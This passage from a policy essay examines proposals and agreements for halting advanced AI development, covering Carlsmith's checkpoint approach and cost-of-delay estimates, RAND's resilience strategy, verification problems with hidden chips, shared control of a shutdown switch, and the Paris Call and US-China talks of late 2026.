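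He disagrees with MIRI about how long a halt could last. He thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, but doubts it could do so for several decades. So he prefers a series of checkpoints to one long pause. Developers would continue safety research, including research done by AI systems, and could take each new step once they had shown it was safe.

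Checkpoints make a halt easier to reverse, but they may also expose developers' methods. To prove that its next model was safe, an American developer might have to show its most valuable methods to an international body with Chinese staff, and it would expect those methods to leak. A leak would help any secret project and so shorten the time the halt could work. A total ban avoids this problem because nobody has to explain anything to inspectors, but it has no agreed way to end.

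Carlsmith also weighs the harm of delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. It might also reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, which he puts at 0.1 per cent a year. On these figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet this threshold.

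The later years of a halt might not reduce the risk enough to justify continuing it. A halt that cut the risk by two percentage points in its first year but only 0.05 points in its tenth would be worth starting, but should end by year ten. Carlsmith cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people alive today and concluded that a delay of more than a few years would generally do them more harm than good. Carlsmith thinks ignoring everyone who comes later would be a glaring moral omission.

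These calculations assume that the alternative to a halt is a superintelligence that could save millions of lives. Halting AI-run firms would do more immediate harm, because people would lose goods and services they already relied on. But a halt that stopped only new automation would avoid most of that harm, which is a strong reason to build an off-ramp that makes such a halt possible.

### Riding out the race instead

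Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out. They do not propose any restraint. They worry that the United States and its rivals will each believe that the first to build AGI will dominate the rest for good, and that this belief could push a government into war or recklessness. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when planners wanted nuclear forces that could ride out an attack and still respond, so that nobody would feel forced to strike first.

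The strategy contains no switch, so the four tests don't apply to it. It could still shorten the decision lag, because a government that would lose less by falling behind has less reason to ignore a warning. In the earlier invented example of two rival countries, a country that stopped alone lost 10 by falling behind and avoided 5 in expected harm, even when its leaders thought the danger was large. If better defences reduced that loss to 4, stopping alone would become the sensible choice.

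If the government ensures that hospitals, waterworks and food suppliers can manage without AI, officials can shut down AI-run firms with less harm, so their levers last longer. Protecting data centres against sabotage and the loss of the grid, however, may make them harder for officials to shut down. Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's crisis exercise wanted resilience mainly for critical infrastructure, along with faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

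Other work from RAND leaves more room for cooperation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers could make cooperation possible.

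### Hidden chips and secret research

Even a very thorough search would miss some chips. One per cent of the world's computing capacity is now about 450,000 H100-equivalents. Anyone who could link that many together would pass the agreement's upper limit in about an hour and a quarter. Scattered clusters of 16 would be much slower and harder to coordinate, which is why the agreement limits cluster size. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of asking owners to declare their chips, because each country would assume that the other was hiding some.

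Research is harder still to check, since it needs no building that a satellite can see. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to match a leader who had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI systems that did research could speed it up again. Large-scale cheating has happened before. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective means of checking compliance.

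These gaps matter most for a ban on superintelligence, because one successful secret project could defeat it. A halt on AI-run businesses can work despite more gaps, because their mines, lorries and power lines would still be visible.

### Who holds the switch

A body that can stop AI everywhere has enormous power over every company and country that relies on AI. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the agreement to monitor researchers and centralise computing, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a reason to prefer the agreement to an unrestrained race, but the risk of misuse remains.

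Carlsmith worries less about national regulators than about whoever would enforce a worldwide halt. A national regulator could stop an AI project without owning one, just as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft without building any. No such neutral body exists between great powers, so whoever enforced a worldwide halt might also end up controlling the most advanced AI. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He also fears that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states during a halt, and thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit this.

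Dividing control reduces the risk of abuse but can make the switch too hard to use. Suppose five bodies share control and decide independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a halt in a real emergency and a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an unnecessary one.

| Rule | Halt in a real emergency | Halt when none is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body can act | almost 100 per cent | 41 per cent |
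| Any three must agree | 94 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| All five must agree | 33 per cent | 0.001 per cent |

Requiring a majority vote to order a halt makes a halt only slightly less likely in a real emergency and prevents nearly all mistaken ones. The rule would perform less well in practice, since governments would not decide independently and allies tend to agree while rivals disagree. An agreement between only the United States and China would have to either require both to consent to a halt or let either one stop the other's industry.

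### A switch that nobody uses

Governments could build everything on MIRI's list and still hesitate until it was too late. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they propose reaching the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust. Britain's government has rejected a domestic kill switch, and none of the main American bills has passed.

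An unused switch could do harm if it made people less careful. Axios quotes President Trump as saying of robots that "we always have something to stop them". Voters who believe this may accept faster automation, although no such device exists for AI that runs in many places at once.

OpenAI's procedure suggests a partial remedy, which is to make stopping the default. A government could let automated firms expand into power generation or chipmaking only under permits that lapse every year unless officials renew them. If ministers couldn't agree on whether a firm was dangerous, its expansion would stop while its existing business carried on. The decision lag would then delay the firm's expansion rather than the government's attempt to stop it. Officials could still renew every permit without reviewing it, and a legislature under pressure could repeal the rule. But repeal would have to happen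 in public, whereas a failure to act usually goes unnoticed.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The broadest recent commitment is the Paris Call, which came out of a meeting that President Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. In the text, which Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop models "within their control", including those still in training or used only in-house. The signatories also promise to work towards common evaluation methods and to share warnings of serious incidents, and policymakers promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

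In an early report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies as signatories. The list published by the Dutch government has nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By signing, Britain endorsed company-run shutdown mechanisms two months after its ministers had rejected a government-run one. Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

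The Paris Call is a weak way to keep a halt possible. It leaves developers to decide when to shut a model down, and it sets neither a deadline for a shutdown to take effect nor a shared limit beyond which a developer must stop. The words "within their control" exclude any model that a customer has downloaded. The main benefit would be faster detection, if companies and governments do warn one another sooner.

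The United States and China have agreed on less, at least in public. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the US government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

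None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, a count of chips or a right to inspect data centres, so neither country could yet check whether the other had stopped. A working incident channel could still help each government learn that the other was alarmed, which each would need to know before risking a halt. If the two governments also put human control of military decisions in writing and found a way to verify it, soldiers could still refuse an order.
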